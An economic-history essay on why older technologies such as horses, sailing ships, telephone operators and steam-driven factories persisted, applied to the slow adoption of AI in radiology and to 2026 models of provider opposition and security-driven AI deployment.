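By 1930, 29% of Iowa farms had a tractor, so Gross goes a little too far in writing that early tractors could not replace horses on corn farms "at any price". That may be true of replacing every horse. Some of these tractors were Farmalls, but from 1925 to 1930 the four manufacturers made about five fixed-tread tractors for every general-purpose one. Many corn farmers evidently found it worth owning a tractor for ploughing alongside a team of horses.

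### Where the horse was good enough

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different places, tasks and years. On a corn farm in 1922, no tractor could cultivate, so the horse's survival in that job shows the tractor's limits rather than the horse's quality. Tractors could plough, often faster than horses. But the farmer had to keep horses for cultivating anyway, so they were good enough for ploughing because using them for it cost very little extra.

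After 1925 a farmer could buy a tractor that did nearly everything, so ordinary costs better explain why adoption stalled. Tractor numbers levelled off around 1929 and did not grow quickly again until the late 1930s. The Farmall was as capable in 1933 as in 1929, but labour was far cheaper, so horses became good enough again on many farms. Manuelli and Seshadri's finding that quality mattered so much also agrees with Gross, since much of the improvement was in the ability to work in row crops.

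Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as quickly in corn counties as in wheat counties, 32.2% of Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930, rather than the actual 25.6%. The gap had almost closed by 1940. A forecaster in 1920 who knew that tractors could pull a plough would also have needed to ask which other farm jobs still required a horse.

### The tractor made horses cheaper

Tractor adoption on the Great Plains delayed adoption in the South by making horses and feed cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, point out that horses live for many years, so the supply cannot shrink quickly when demand falls. As farmers on the Great Plains bought tractors and needed fewer horses, the price of horses dropped. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Tractors also freed land that had grown feed, and the larger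 harvests lowered the prices of crops, including hay and oats.

In 1922 Ford cut the price of its popular Fordson tractor from $625 to $395. A farmer who compared that with 1915 horse prices would have overestimated the gain from switching, because horses were getting cheaper too. Many historians have found small differences in cost between tractors and horses in these years, which may therefore be a sign that the horse market was adjusting as it should.

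Manuelli and Seshadri's finding that horse prices hardly affected tractor adoption seems to contradict Olmstead and Rhode's argument, but that argument also covers feed, the largest expense. The purchase price is a small part of a horse's lifetime cost, and holding it fixed does not test the effect of cheaper feed.

Horse breeders reacted to the tractor sooner than horse owners did. Olmstead and Rhode found that the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of rearing one fell sharply in the early 1920s, and the share of young animals fell with it. Like a newcomer choosing a machine, someone deciding whether to raise a colt had to cover the full cost, while someone who already owned a healthy horse only had to feed it. The number of working horses and mules peaked in 1923, and millions were still at work decades after breeding had become a bad investment.

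### Did steamships make sailing ships better?

Falling prices helped horses compete without any effort from the people who raised them. The "sailing ship effect" is the stronger claim that makers of an old technology improve it faster because a new one threatens it. The usual source is S. C. Gilfillan's 1935 history of ship design, and W. H. Ward named the idea in 1967. Rickard's *The Sailing Ship Effect* repeats the popular version, that sailing ships improved more in the 50 years after the steamship appeared than in the previous 300.

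Filatrella and De Liso (2019), in *Predicting one type of technological motion?*, show how such an effect could work. In their model, two firms sell rival technologies and customers favour the one that performs better. Each firm decides how much to spend on research, and the gain in performance from that spending is:

> gain = spending × efficiency of research × e^(−*M* ÷ (*M* − *P*))

Here *P* is the technology's present performance and *M* is the physical limit on it. When *P* is far below *M*, the last term is about 0.37. It falls towards zero as *P* approaches *M*, so a technology near its limit is very expensive to improve. A firm with no rival spends nothing on research. When a rival appears, the firm starts spending to keep its customers, and the new technology overtakes the old one later and at a higher level of performance than it would have without that spending.

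The model is not evidence that this ever happened. It assumes that a firm without a rival has no reason to improve its product, so the arrival of a rival always leads to a burst of improvement. But shipbuilders were competing with other builders of sailing ships long before steam.

Historians who have looked for the sailing ship effect disagree. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two cases that others had treated as model examples, found the effect in neither, and concluded that it is probably rare. Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, found no sign of it among sailing ships, because builders had modernised them before steamships became serious competitors. But De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?*, ran a new statistical analysis of the competition between sail and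 steam and found that the effect did occur.

Mendonça's later work is less clear-cut. Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, studied the average size of British merchant ships from 1865 to 1914. A standard test found no link between the growth of sailing ships and that of steamships in the previous year. They then sorted each year's growth into five classes, from very slow to very fast, and used a model that allows for irregular relationships. In that model, changes in sailing ships followed changes in steamships, but not the reverse.

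That result comes from only 50 years of data, and one technology's progress can follow another's without anyone responding to a threat. New hull materials let builders make both kinds of ship larger. Steamships may also have taken over the shorter routes, leaving sailing ships with long hauls of bulk cargo, for which large ships are cheaper. The average sailing ship would then have grown even if nobody had set out to improve it.

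A steamship had to carry its own coal, which took up space that could have held cargo. *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890* explains that sailing ships therefore stayed cheaper beyond a certain distance, and that this distance grew as engines used less coal. In 1865 the longest route on which steam could compete was the Mediterranean fruit trade, at about 3,000 miles.

Steamships even created work for sailing ships, which were the cheapest way to get coal to the ports around the world where steamships refuelled. *The Collier Problem* quotes an estimate that the British steamship company P&O needed 170 sailing ships to supply coal for 50 steamers. This demand would have kept sailing ships in use for decades whether or not their builders felt threatened.

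### What ended the horse's hold

Growth in farm size did less to end the use of horses than David's account of the reaper might suggest. Olmstead and Rhode compared tractor ownership across the American states between 1920 and 1959. They estimated that larger farms explain about 8% of the rise in the odds that a farm had a tractor, and that the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages explains another 22%. Most of the rest came from changes shared by all states, which they attribute partly to better tractors, though these would include anything else that changed nationwide.

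Farm size was also partly a result of tractor adoption, since a farm too small for a tractor could expand to suit one. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who said their tractors were profitable had taken on more land, an average of about 120 acres each.

Rising wages and better tractors together replaced horses, and their effects are hard to separate. In 1940, when most new tractors could already work in row crops, four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor still kept horses or mules. Farm wages then doubled in ten years. The share of all farms with a tractor and no horses or mules rose from 4.5% in 1940 to 37.6% in 1954. Getting rid of the last horse also saved a lot of labour, since somebody had to feed and clean the animals every day. Government estimates for 1944 put the labour saved by tractors at 1.7 billion hours a year, including 760 million from caring for fewer animals.

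Southern cotton farms faced a similar problem with workers instead of horses. Nobody had yet built a practical cotton-picking machine, so landowners secured the many workers they needed at harvest through year-long tenancy and sharecropping contracts. Because those workers were already on the farm in spring, ploughing with a tractor saved little. Gross reports that fewer than 5% of farms in the sharecropping states had a tractor in 1940. In Texas and Oklahoma, farmers could hire migrant workers for the harvest alone, and tractors spread about as fast in the 1930s as in much of the rest of the country.

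In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, the share of farms with a tractor rose from 4% in 1940 to 47% in 1959. Mechanical cotton pickers came into use in those years, but workers were also leaving for better-paid jobs in the cities, so the picker probably accounts for only part of the rise.

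## Incumbents built into a larger system: telephone operators and factory power

Farmers kept horses partly because early tractors could not do every job on a corn farm. By contrast, a machine could connect a telephone call by 1889, but telephone companies had built the rest of their business around operators, so replacing the operators also meant changing telephones, numbers, bills and buildings. Factory owners who wanted to replace steam engines with electric motors had a similar problem.

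### What operators did besides connecting calls

In a city with several exchanges, a call usually passed through two operators. An "A" operator saw a lamp light up on her switchboard, asked the caller for the number and passed the request to a "B" operator, who rang the other line and completed the connection. The A operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. Other operators looked up numbers, set up long-distance calls and dealt with faults.

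AT&T's early automatic equipment had failed to improve on this service. When the company recommended machines for large cities in 1917, its engineers expected the number of operators needed to fall by 70–80%. Norfolk, Virginia, got the first AT&T dial telephones in 1919. Dial service reached only 60% of the system by 1940, and converting the rest took until 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the early part of the delay to how closely call switching was tied to the rest of AT&T's business. They call it an integral task, meaning one connected to so many others that automating it means changing them too. A household can buy a washing machine and leave its other routines alone, but AT&T had to change most of its business to automate switching.

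| Part of the business | With operators | With automatic switching |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones | Callers lifted the receiver and spoke | Every customer needed a telephone with a dial |
| Numbers | An exchange name and four digits | Something a caller could dial |
| Directories | Listed exchange names and numbers | New directories for every customer before the change |
| Billing | Operators timed calls and wrote tickets | Another way to monitor calls |
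| Buildings | Rooms of switchboards | New equipment and wiring, sometimes a new building |
| Customers' habits | Asked an operator for help | Had to learn to dial, and some objected |
| Prices | Reflected a large wage bill | Reflected a large equipment bill, but regulators had to approve any change |

Exchange names might have prevented dialling altogether, because a caller could ask an operator for "Main 2345" but a dial had only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers, so that the caller could dial the first three letters of the exchange name, MAI, as 624. The company also used newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations to teach people to dial.

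Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to explain why a company might not automate such a task even when the machine works. In a simplified example, ten activities, such as billing and directory work, depend on switching. Automating the switching saves $10 a year on each activity. But the activities still run in the old way, and the billing office, for example, needs tickets that nobody now writes. This mismatch costs $15 per activity, so the company would lose $5 on each.

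If the company also automates the ten activities, it saves another $10 on each and the mismatch disappears, so the total saving is $200 a year. But it must pay for eleven changes instead of one. The company gains if each change costs $15 a year, for a total of $165, but should keep its operators if each costs $20, for a total of $220. A company in this position will therefore either keep its existing system or change nearly all of it.

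Feigenbaum and Gross did not measure the cost of a mismatch, which their model assumes. They do have evidence that automation changed more than the switchboard. Using census records from 1910 to 1940, they found that in cities of up to 100,000 people, the change to dial cut the number of operators by nearly half, while telephone companies hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. AT&T's engineers had predicted a 70–80% cut in operators, but for larger cities. People still had to handle long-distance calls, emergencies and requests for information.

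### Why large cities changed first

The number of possible connections between *n* subscribers is:

> *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections. A city with 45,000 subscribers has just over a billion, so 45 times as many subscribers means about 2,000 times as many connections.

Operators handled only the calls people made, so their work did not grow 2,000-fold. Size mattered because an operator could reach and remember only a limited number of sockets and exchange names, respectively. In a small town one operator could complete a call alone, but in a large city she had to pass it on.

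Feigenbaum and Gross's model assumes that the cost of manual switching rises with the square of the number of subscribers. Figures they cite elsewhere suggest a gentler rise. At busy times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour, or about 14 seconds a call, and a B operator handled 800 to 1,000, or about four seconds a call, so adding a B operator increased the labour per call by a little over a quarter. Some calls needed a third operator, and the extra steps also made connections slower and mistakes more likely.

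Recruiting operators was also a problem. The American telephone industry had nearly 190,000 operators by 1930, mostly young women, and a writer that year warned that AT&T would soon need most of the young women in the cities. But Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that cities where more young women already had jobs automated sooner. City size was a much better predictor of when a city automated.

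In Feigenbaum and Gross's data, 98% of the 50 largest cities had at least some dial service by 1940, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. They also report that cities that first got dial service in 1921–25 averaged 117,000 adults in 1910, while those still without it in 1940 averaged 4,000.

Small towns waited for automatic exchanges because converting a small exchange saved the labor of only a few operators but still required new telephones, directories, equipment and training. AT&T had a standard conversion procedure by the 1920s, so the towns were not waiting for anyone to work out the redesign. AT&T replaced its last manual exchange in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island, which then had about 2,000 people.

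A handful of independent companies bought Strowger's automatic switches very early for small exchanges, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night. Without a machine, a village with no night operator had no telephone service at night, so even an unreliable machine could be an improvement.

### Was AT&T too unusual to be a guide?

From 1913 AT&T was in effect a regulated monopoly. Few of its customers could leave for a rival with better service, and regulators limited its profits, so it may have had little reason to cut costs. If so, the 89 years would be due more to monopoly than to anything about operators.

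Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged AT&T to buy machines. Regulators allowed the company a certain return on invested capital, so new equipment could justify higher prices. Newspapers often reported a price rise when a town changed to dial. They also point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state-owned postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries, so neither example shows how quickly competing companies would have automated.

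Thousands of independent telephone companies entered the business after the original patents expired in 1894. By 1904 some were running automatic exchanges in Chicago, Dayton, Grand Rapids and two Massachusetts cities, and AT&T sent people to study them. These companies adopted automatic switching at least 15 years before AT&T did. Competition may have pushed them, or the choice may have been easier because they had no large manual network to convert. Most independents still used operators, however, so competition did not make automatic switching worthwhile everywhere.

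American factories had thousands of competing owners and no price regulator, yet electric motors took about 35 years to become the main way of driving their machines.

### Electric motors on old shafts

In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel usually turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. The shafts turned all day, however many machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

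The first electric motor probably went to work in an American factory in 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes three ways manufacturers used motors over the next 45 years.

| Method | How it worked | When it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Line shaft drive | One large motor replaced the steam engine and turned the same shafts | 1880s and 1890s |
| Group drive | Each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines | 1900s and 1910s |
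| Unit drive | Each machine had its own motor | 1920s onwards |

At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver without changing the factory floor.

Electric motors made up less than 5% of the power capacity driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Steam was good enough for many owners in the early years. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of production, so a factory with total costs of $1 million a year would save at most about $7,500 annually.

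Unit drive was worth more because it let owners rearrange the factory. They could place machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth. With no shafts overhead, cranes could move loads anywhere in the building, and the rooms were brighter and cleaner. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. The engineering professor F. B. Crocker reported in 1901 that factories often raised output 20–30% with the same workers and floor space. His figures came from manufacturers who had already chosen electricity, so they are probably too high for factories in general.

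If a factory with $1 million in costs spent $300,000 of it on wages, even a 10% rise in output per worker would save about $27,000 a year, more than three times the largest fuel saving. But the owner would need to move the machines and perhaps put up a new building to get that rise.

Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as shared motors, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. A shared motor only had to meet its machines' average demand, since they rarely all ran hard at once. Manufacturers also had to wait for suitable equipment, because toolmakers designed their machines for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

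### The productivity delay

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, connect this slow change to a puzzling jump in American manufacturing productivity. For about thirty years before the First World War, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

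David and Wright attribute the delay largely to "still serviceable" steam and water plants, which were not worth replacing. Electricity prices fell sharply after 1914, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave companies a reason to build new factories designed for electric power. Industrial wages, adjusted for inflation, were also 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade before, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. This gave employers more reason to save labour, regardless of how their machines were powered.

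Paul David first made the argument in 1990, as a parallel for the slow effect of computers. He restated it in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), tying the surge specifically to unit drive.

Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used North Carolina's published yearly reports on individual factories to measure what happened inside those that bought motors, which national figures cannot show. The data cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Damron compared each mill before and after it electrified with mills that had not changed over the same years. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10%, and by about 9% after allowing for the extra spindles and horsepower.

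These gains are worthwhile but too small to explain the national surge in a simple way. Motors' share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points in the 1920s. If the factories that changed over each gained 9%, manufacturing as a whole would have gained about 2%, but productivity rose by 76% over the decade. Even the 25% gain in output per worker that Damron found by following factories in other industries would imply only about 6%. Yet David's 1990 paper and a 2019 study attribute between a quarter and half of the decade's growth to electrification.

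Part of the explanation may be that Damron counts a mill as electrified from its first motor. A factory that moved from group drive to unit drive in 1925 was already electrified by this measure, so its later gain would not count as an effect of electrification. On this reading, David is right that the surge came from reorganising factories rather than from buying motors. Rising wages and new management methods may also explain more of the surge.

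### Old plant or unfinished redesign

A factory owner could have two good reasons to put off electricity. The steam engine still worked, and its price was a sunk cost. Electricity was also most valuable in a redesigned factory, and engineers and toolmakers spent years working out how to design one.

New factories help separate these reasons because they had no old engine to replace. If working steam plants were the only obstacle, new factories should have adopted the best electric design immediately. If the design was unfinished, they should have been slow to adopt it too.

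New factories were also held back at first. A new cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, ran entirely on electricity from 1894. Its owners had chosen the most expensive proposal they received, but each of its 17 motors still drove a group of machines. In the 1890s most engineers advised against individual motors except for the largest machines, so the mill could not have been built like a 1920s factory at any reasonable price.

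Britain built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electricity about as widely as American ones. David and Wright think Britain caught up quickly because it could copy methods that American companies had spent decades developing. British factories also had many old steam engines, so old engines alone cannot explain why American factories took so long to electrify.

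By about 1915, a mill's existing plant mattered more in whether it used electricity. Nearly all new cotton mills in North Carolina started with electricity, while many established mills still used steam. Of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity, and three of those had bought an existing factory. In 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older. One shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old shafts in 1962.

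Damron's comparison of steam and water mills is the clearest evidence that the existing power source mattered. Both kinds of mill drove their machines through shafts and belts, so they would have needed much the same redesign to use electricity. But a water wheel costs very little to run once built, while a steam engine burns coal every day. Mills that used only steam were about 8 percentage points more likely than water-powered mills to adopt electricity by the next report. Location could explain some of the difference if riverside mills were further from power lines.

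Other results also suggest that redesign mattered. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills with none. Mills that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1% more, which could easily be chance. But this comparison is between different mills, and the partly electric ones were much larger. Damron also could not tell whether the all-electric mills had rearranged their machines.

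The two reasons also reinforce each other. Redesign adds to the cost of switching, so an owner with a cheap, working engine needs a larger gain to justify the new system than a newcomer does. At AT&T, the two reasons mattered at different times. Before 1919, the company was still improving the machines and working out how to fit them into its network. After that it knew how to convert an exchange, so the long wait in small towns is better evidence than the earlier delay that the operators there were good enough.

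Other factories may have kept steam engines that were no longer good enough because their owners could not buy power or borrow enough to convert. In North Carolina industries other than textiles, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric station were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories between 30 and 70 kilometres away were not. Five of the 19 late cotton mills without electricity were in towns where no other mill had it. Money may have been an obstacle too. Factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those with a single owner, although the gap shrank to about 3 points among factories in the same industry with similar amounts of capital.

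## Telling a good incumbent from a weak machine or a blocked one

A count of electric motors in 1925 could not show whether a factory had stayed with steam because its engine was worth keeping or because it could not get power or a loan. The same problem arises with any stalled technology, because a good existing solution is only one of at least five common explanations.

| Explanation | What an observer should find if it is right |
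|---|---|
| The existing solution is good enough | The new system works in ordinary use and people are free to buy it, but its estimated gain is smaller than the cost of switching. People with the worst existing solutions adopt first |
| The machine is worse than its tests suggest | Trials in ordinary use show much smaller gains than the tests did, and people who get the machine free stop using it |
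| Rules or liability block it | Use jumps when the rule changes, though the machine stays the same |
| The people who decide would lose by it | The same machine spreads faster where the decision-makers' income does not depend on the old method |
| People already use it without noticing | An inventory of what is inside products finds it, though user surveys and billing records do not |

More than one of these explanations can be right at once, so it helps to estimate how much of the delay each accounts for. Radiology is a good case for this because software has matched radiologists on some tests for almost ten years, and regulators and insurers keep detailed records.

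### Hinton's prediction and the ten years since

In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on many things outside Hinton's field. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis.

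The ten years are now up. The table's workforce figures come from *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, published by the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Its two counts of AI products authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, come from Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) and from RT Medical, a Brazilian company. The insurance records come from *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026).

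| United States | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI products authorised for radiology | 25 (2016) | 1,164 (March 2026) |
| Radiologists in practice | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) |
| Training places offered in a year | 1,090 (2010) | 1,449 (2025) |
| AI services billed in a year, among about 16 million privately insured adults | 335 (2018) | 6,939 (2023) |

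About 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One, and roughly half now use it in some way. But in Zhang and colleagues' records, insurers had paid for separately billed AI software for only about one in 1,900 patients. Three-quarters of those services were one type of product, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan.

The number of radiologists is a poor test of Hinton's prediction, because cheaper reading can lead doctors to order more scans. Mousa gives an earlier example in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. In the United States, where hospitals were making the same change, scans per insured person rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, and radiologists kept their jobs.

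Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's work. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time on it and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Radiologists who work from home probably spend more of their day reading. Even so, AI could have done everything Hinton predicted without eliminating the profession.

### What the trials found

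CheXNet, a 2017 model, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Mousa explains why such results did not carry over easily to hospitals. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the training data, and one radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Most models also answer only one question about one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work.

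The FDA does not require most makers to settle this question with a trial. The maker of software that assists doctors need only show that the software is equivalent to a product already on sale. A team led by MIT researchers checked 1,059 authorised radiology products and found registered prospective trials, which follow patients from the time of the scan, for only three, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

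A 2023 Danish study by Plesner and colleagues shows how much scan-reading an AI system might take over on its own. They set software to miss almost nothing and ran it on the chest X-rays of 1,529 hospital patients. It caught 99% of the abnormal X-rays and correctly cleared 28% of the normal ones. Because most of the X-rays were abnormal, those it cleared were only about 8% of the total. The proportion would be higher in screening, where most people are healthy.

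The longest record of AI working with doctors is for mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. Computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots for a radiologist to check, did well in trials in the 1990s. The FDA approved it in 1998, and in 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they used it on about 74% of the country's mammograms.

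A study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002 found that doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer than before. A 2004 experiment may explain why. Specialists who read films with the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. The difference was largest where the software had missed the cancer, so the readers apparently took the lack of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

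Newer software has done better. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 80,000 women, which Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the others, whereas two radiologists read every mammogram in the comparison group. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.1 in the comparison group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support.

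That saving came from removing a second reader. In the United States, a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The same software could still help find more cancers there, but the case for buying it would be weaker.

A 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests why showing radiologists an AI's predictions does not reliably improve their diagnoses, although showing them the patient's history does. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and did not account for the overlap between the information they and the AI had seen. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

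### How much each explanation carries in radiology

Rules and liability are now the largest obstacle to AI that reads scans without a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Mousa reports that malpractice insurers commonly refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes the head of New York City's public hospitals as saying that AI could already replace many radiologists, and disputes his view. His hospitals would save money, so his opinion is weak evidence about the software, but it suggests that some buyers are waiting for permission.

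Payment rules can strongly affect use. Radiologists took up computer-aided detection software once Medicare paid them $7 to use it, even though it did not find more cancer. But the rules are partly a response to results like these, so it is hard to tell whether payment rules are blocking a tool or the tool performs worse in practice than in tests. If a large trial showed that AI could safely read some type of scan alone and insurers still refused to pay, we could tell that payment was the obstacle.

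The eye test IDx-DR provides a partial check. It examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, and the FDA lets it work without a doctor reading the image. Medicare pays for such autonomous tests, and the maker covers the damages if the software errs while a clinic is following the instructions. Many people with diabetes get no eye examination at all, so there is often no existing solution to replace. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' records, all the AI services other than the heart-scan analysis were used a total of 3,558 times in six years. Those records leave out Medicare patients, and the billing code for the eye test dates only from 2021. Still, permission and payment did not lead to rapid adoption among the patients in the records.

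Disappointing performance is the main obstacle for software that assists radiologists, which they are free to use. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 70% of radiologists had a positive view of AI, but only 46% said its accuracy had met their expectations. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who calls himself an optimist about AI, told Issue Number One that it forces him to make more decisions every day. In Britain, 75% of radiology departments use AI to find features on scans. Drafting reports was the most successful use for cutting workload, but only 24% of departments said it had helped, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*.

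These complaints are about the products on sale, which lag behind the best models. A company that retrains an authorised model needs new approval, so a hospital may be using software that is several years old. The MASAI result suggests that poor performance will explain less of the slow adoption as newer systems come into clinical use.

If calling radiologists good enough means that replacing their reading would save too little, the evidence is against it. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, so if 38,306 radiologists each spend 36% of their time reading, the reading costs about $7.9 billion a year. Employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026, and 1,470 of those had been open for more than 60 days. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that scan volume has grown faster than the number of radiologists and that the share leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014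 to 2.5% in 2022. Because hospitals cannot hire enough radiologists, the existing solution is unlikely to be the main obstacle to automation.

A good incumbent is a better explanation for the slow spread of tools that assist radiologists. A radiologist who must read the scan anyway gains little from a machine that also reads it, much as corn farmers gained little from early tractors. But the law requires a doctor to read the scan, which is part of why the radiologist's reading is good enough.

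There is little evidence that radiologists block AI to protect their income. In 2020 the profession's two main American bodies told the FDA that they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that reads scans without a doctor's confirmation. Fear of losing fees could explain that position, but so could radiologists' memory of computer-aided detection. The reason the two bodies gave was that AI's performance was uncertain and varied between hospitals.

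Unnoticed use accounts for part of the gap between more than a thousand authorised products and a few thousand billed services. GE HealthCare's authorised devices include software that positions patients in a CT scanner and sharpens MRI images, according to AuntMinnie's *GE HealthCare again tops FDA AI device list*. Hospitals buy this software with the scanner, so it does not appear in billing records like those Zhang and colleagues used, and a radiologist answering a survey may not think of it as AI. The software has little bearing on Hinton's prediction because it does not diagnose anything.

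### Doctors who support AI until it replaces their fee

Two theoretical papers from 2026 describe how sensible decisions could slow adoption even when the AI is good, but neither measures whether this has happened.

Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, published in November, consider doctors who earn a fee for each scan they review. AI first helps with parts of the job, such as taking measurements, which saves the doctor time while the fee stays the same. Later it can do the whole reading, and the fee disappears. The providers' gain from each scan that moves to AI is:

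> *s*(*q*) = *B*(*q*) − *m* × *x*(*q*)

Here *q* is the AI's capability, *B* is the saving from its help, *m* is the doctor's profit on one paid review, and *x* is the number of paid reviews lost per scan. Both *B* and *x* rise as the AI improves, but *B* rises first. Providers support AI while *s* is above zero and oppose it once *s* is below zero. They eventually turn against it if:

> *m* × *x*(∞) > *B*(∞)

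In words, the review income they would lose to a perfect AI must exceed everything it would save them.

Suppose the profit on a review is $20 and AI can save at most $10 a scan. The proportions below follow the paper's example, in which scans vary in difficulty and AI can help with a scan well before it can replace the doctor.

| Scans AI can help with | Scans AI can read alone | Saving per scan | Review profit lost per scan | Providers' gain |
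|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2% | $1.59 | $0.46 | +$1.13 |
| 50% | 16% | $5.00 | $3.17 | +$1.83 |
| 84% | 50% | $8.41 | $10.00 | −$1.59 |
| 98% | 84% | $9.77 | $16.83 | −$7.05 |

Providers matter because they influence the public body or insurer that decides how widely to use AI. If that body gives a dollar of benefit to patients twice the weight of a dollar to providers, then in the last row it stops expanding AI use when having AI read one more scan would still benefit patients by about $3.50, compared with about 80 cents in the row above. Better AI has therefore widened the gap between the level of adoption that is best for patients and the level they get, though AI may still read more scans in total. At the earlier stages, when providers gain, they push AI use further than is good for patients.

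Providers may also influence how many paid reviews the rules require alongside AI. In that case they accept wider adoption, and patients pay for reviews that are worth less than they cost.

All this depends on doctors earning a fee for each reading. Danish hospital doctors receive salaries, so an AI that cleared normal chest X-rays would not directly cut their pay. Fooken and colleagues predict stronger opposition where doctors earn fees, which researchers could test by comparing countries or payment schemes. Doctors' current use of AI fits the model. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that the most common uses in a 2026 survey were summarising research and writing notes, neither of which takes away a fee. But those tasks are also easier and safer to hand over. Fooken and colleagues say they are not attributing motives to anyone.

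### Firms that keep an older AI

In the other model, the existing solution is itself an AI system. Choi (2026) observes in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* that a more capable system is often useful because a firm lets it read more data and act in more places, which also increases the damage if an attacker takes control of it. The firm can respond by spending more on security or using the system less.

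Choi writes *θ* for the AI's capability, *λ* for how much a successful attack would cost the firm, and *μ* for how well organised the firm is to use AI. Once the risk is large enough for the firm to spend money on security (when *λθ* is above 1), its best level of deployment is:

> *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*)

More capability raises the first term and also raises the amount subtracted. The second effect is larger, and so better AI leads the firm to use less of it, when:

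> *λ* > 1 and *θ* < *λ*

For deployment to fall as capability rises, attacks must be costly and the AI must not yet be capable enough for its extra output to outweigh the extra risk. Choi sets both *λ* and *μ* at 2 for health care, and deployment falls from 1.50 at a capability of 0.5 to 1.00 at a capability of 2, then rises to 1.68 at a capability of 5. For retail, with *λ* at 0.71, deployment rises throughout.

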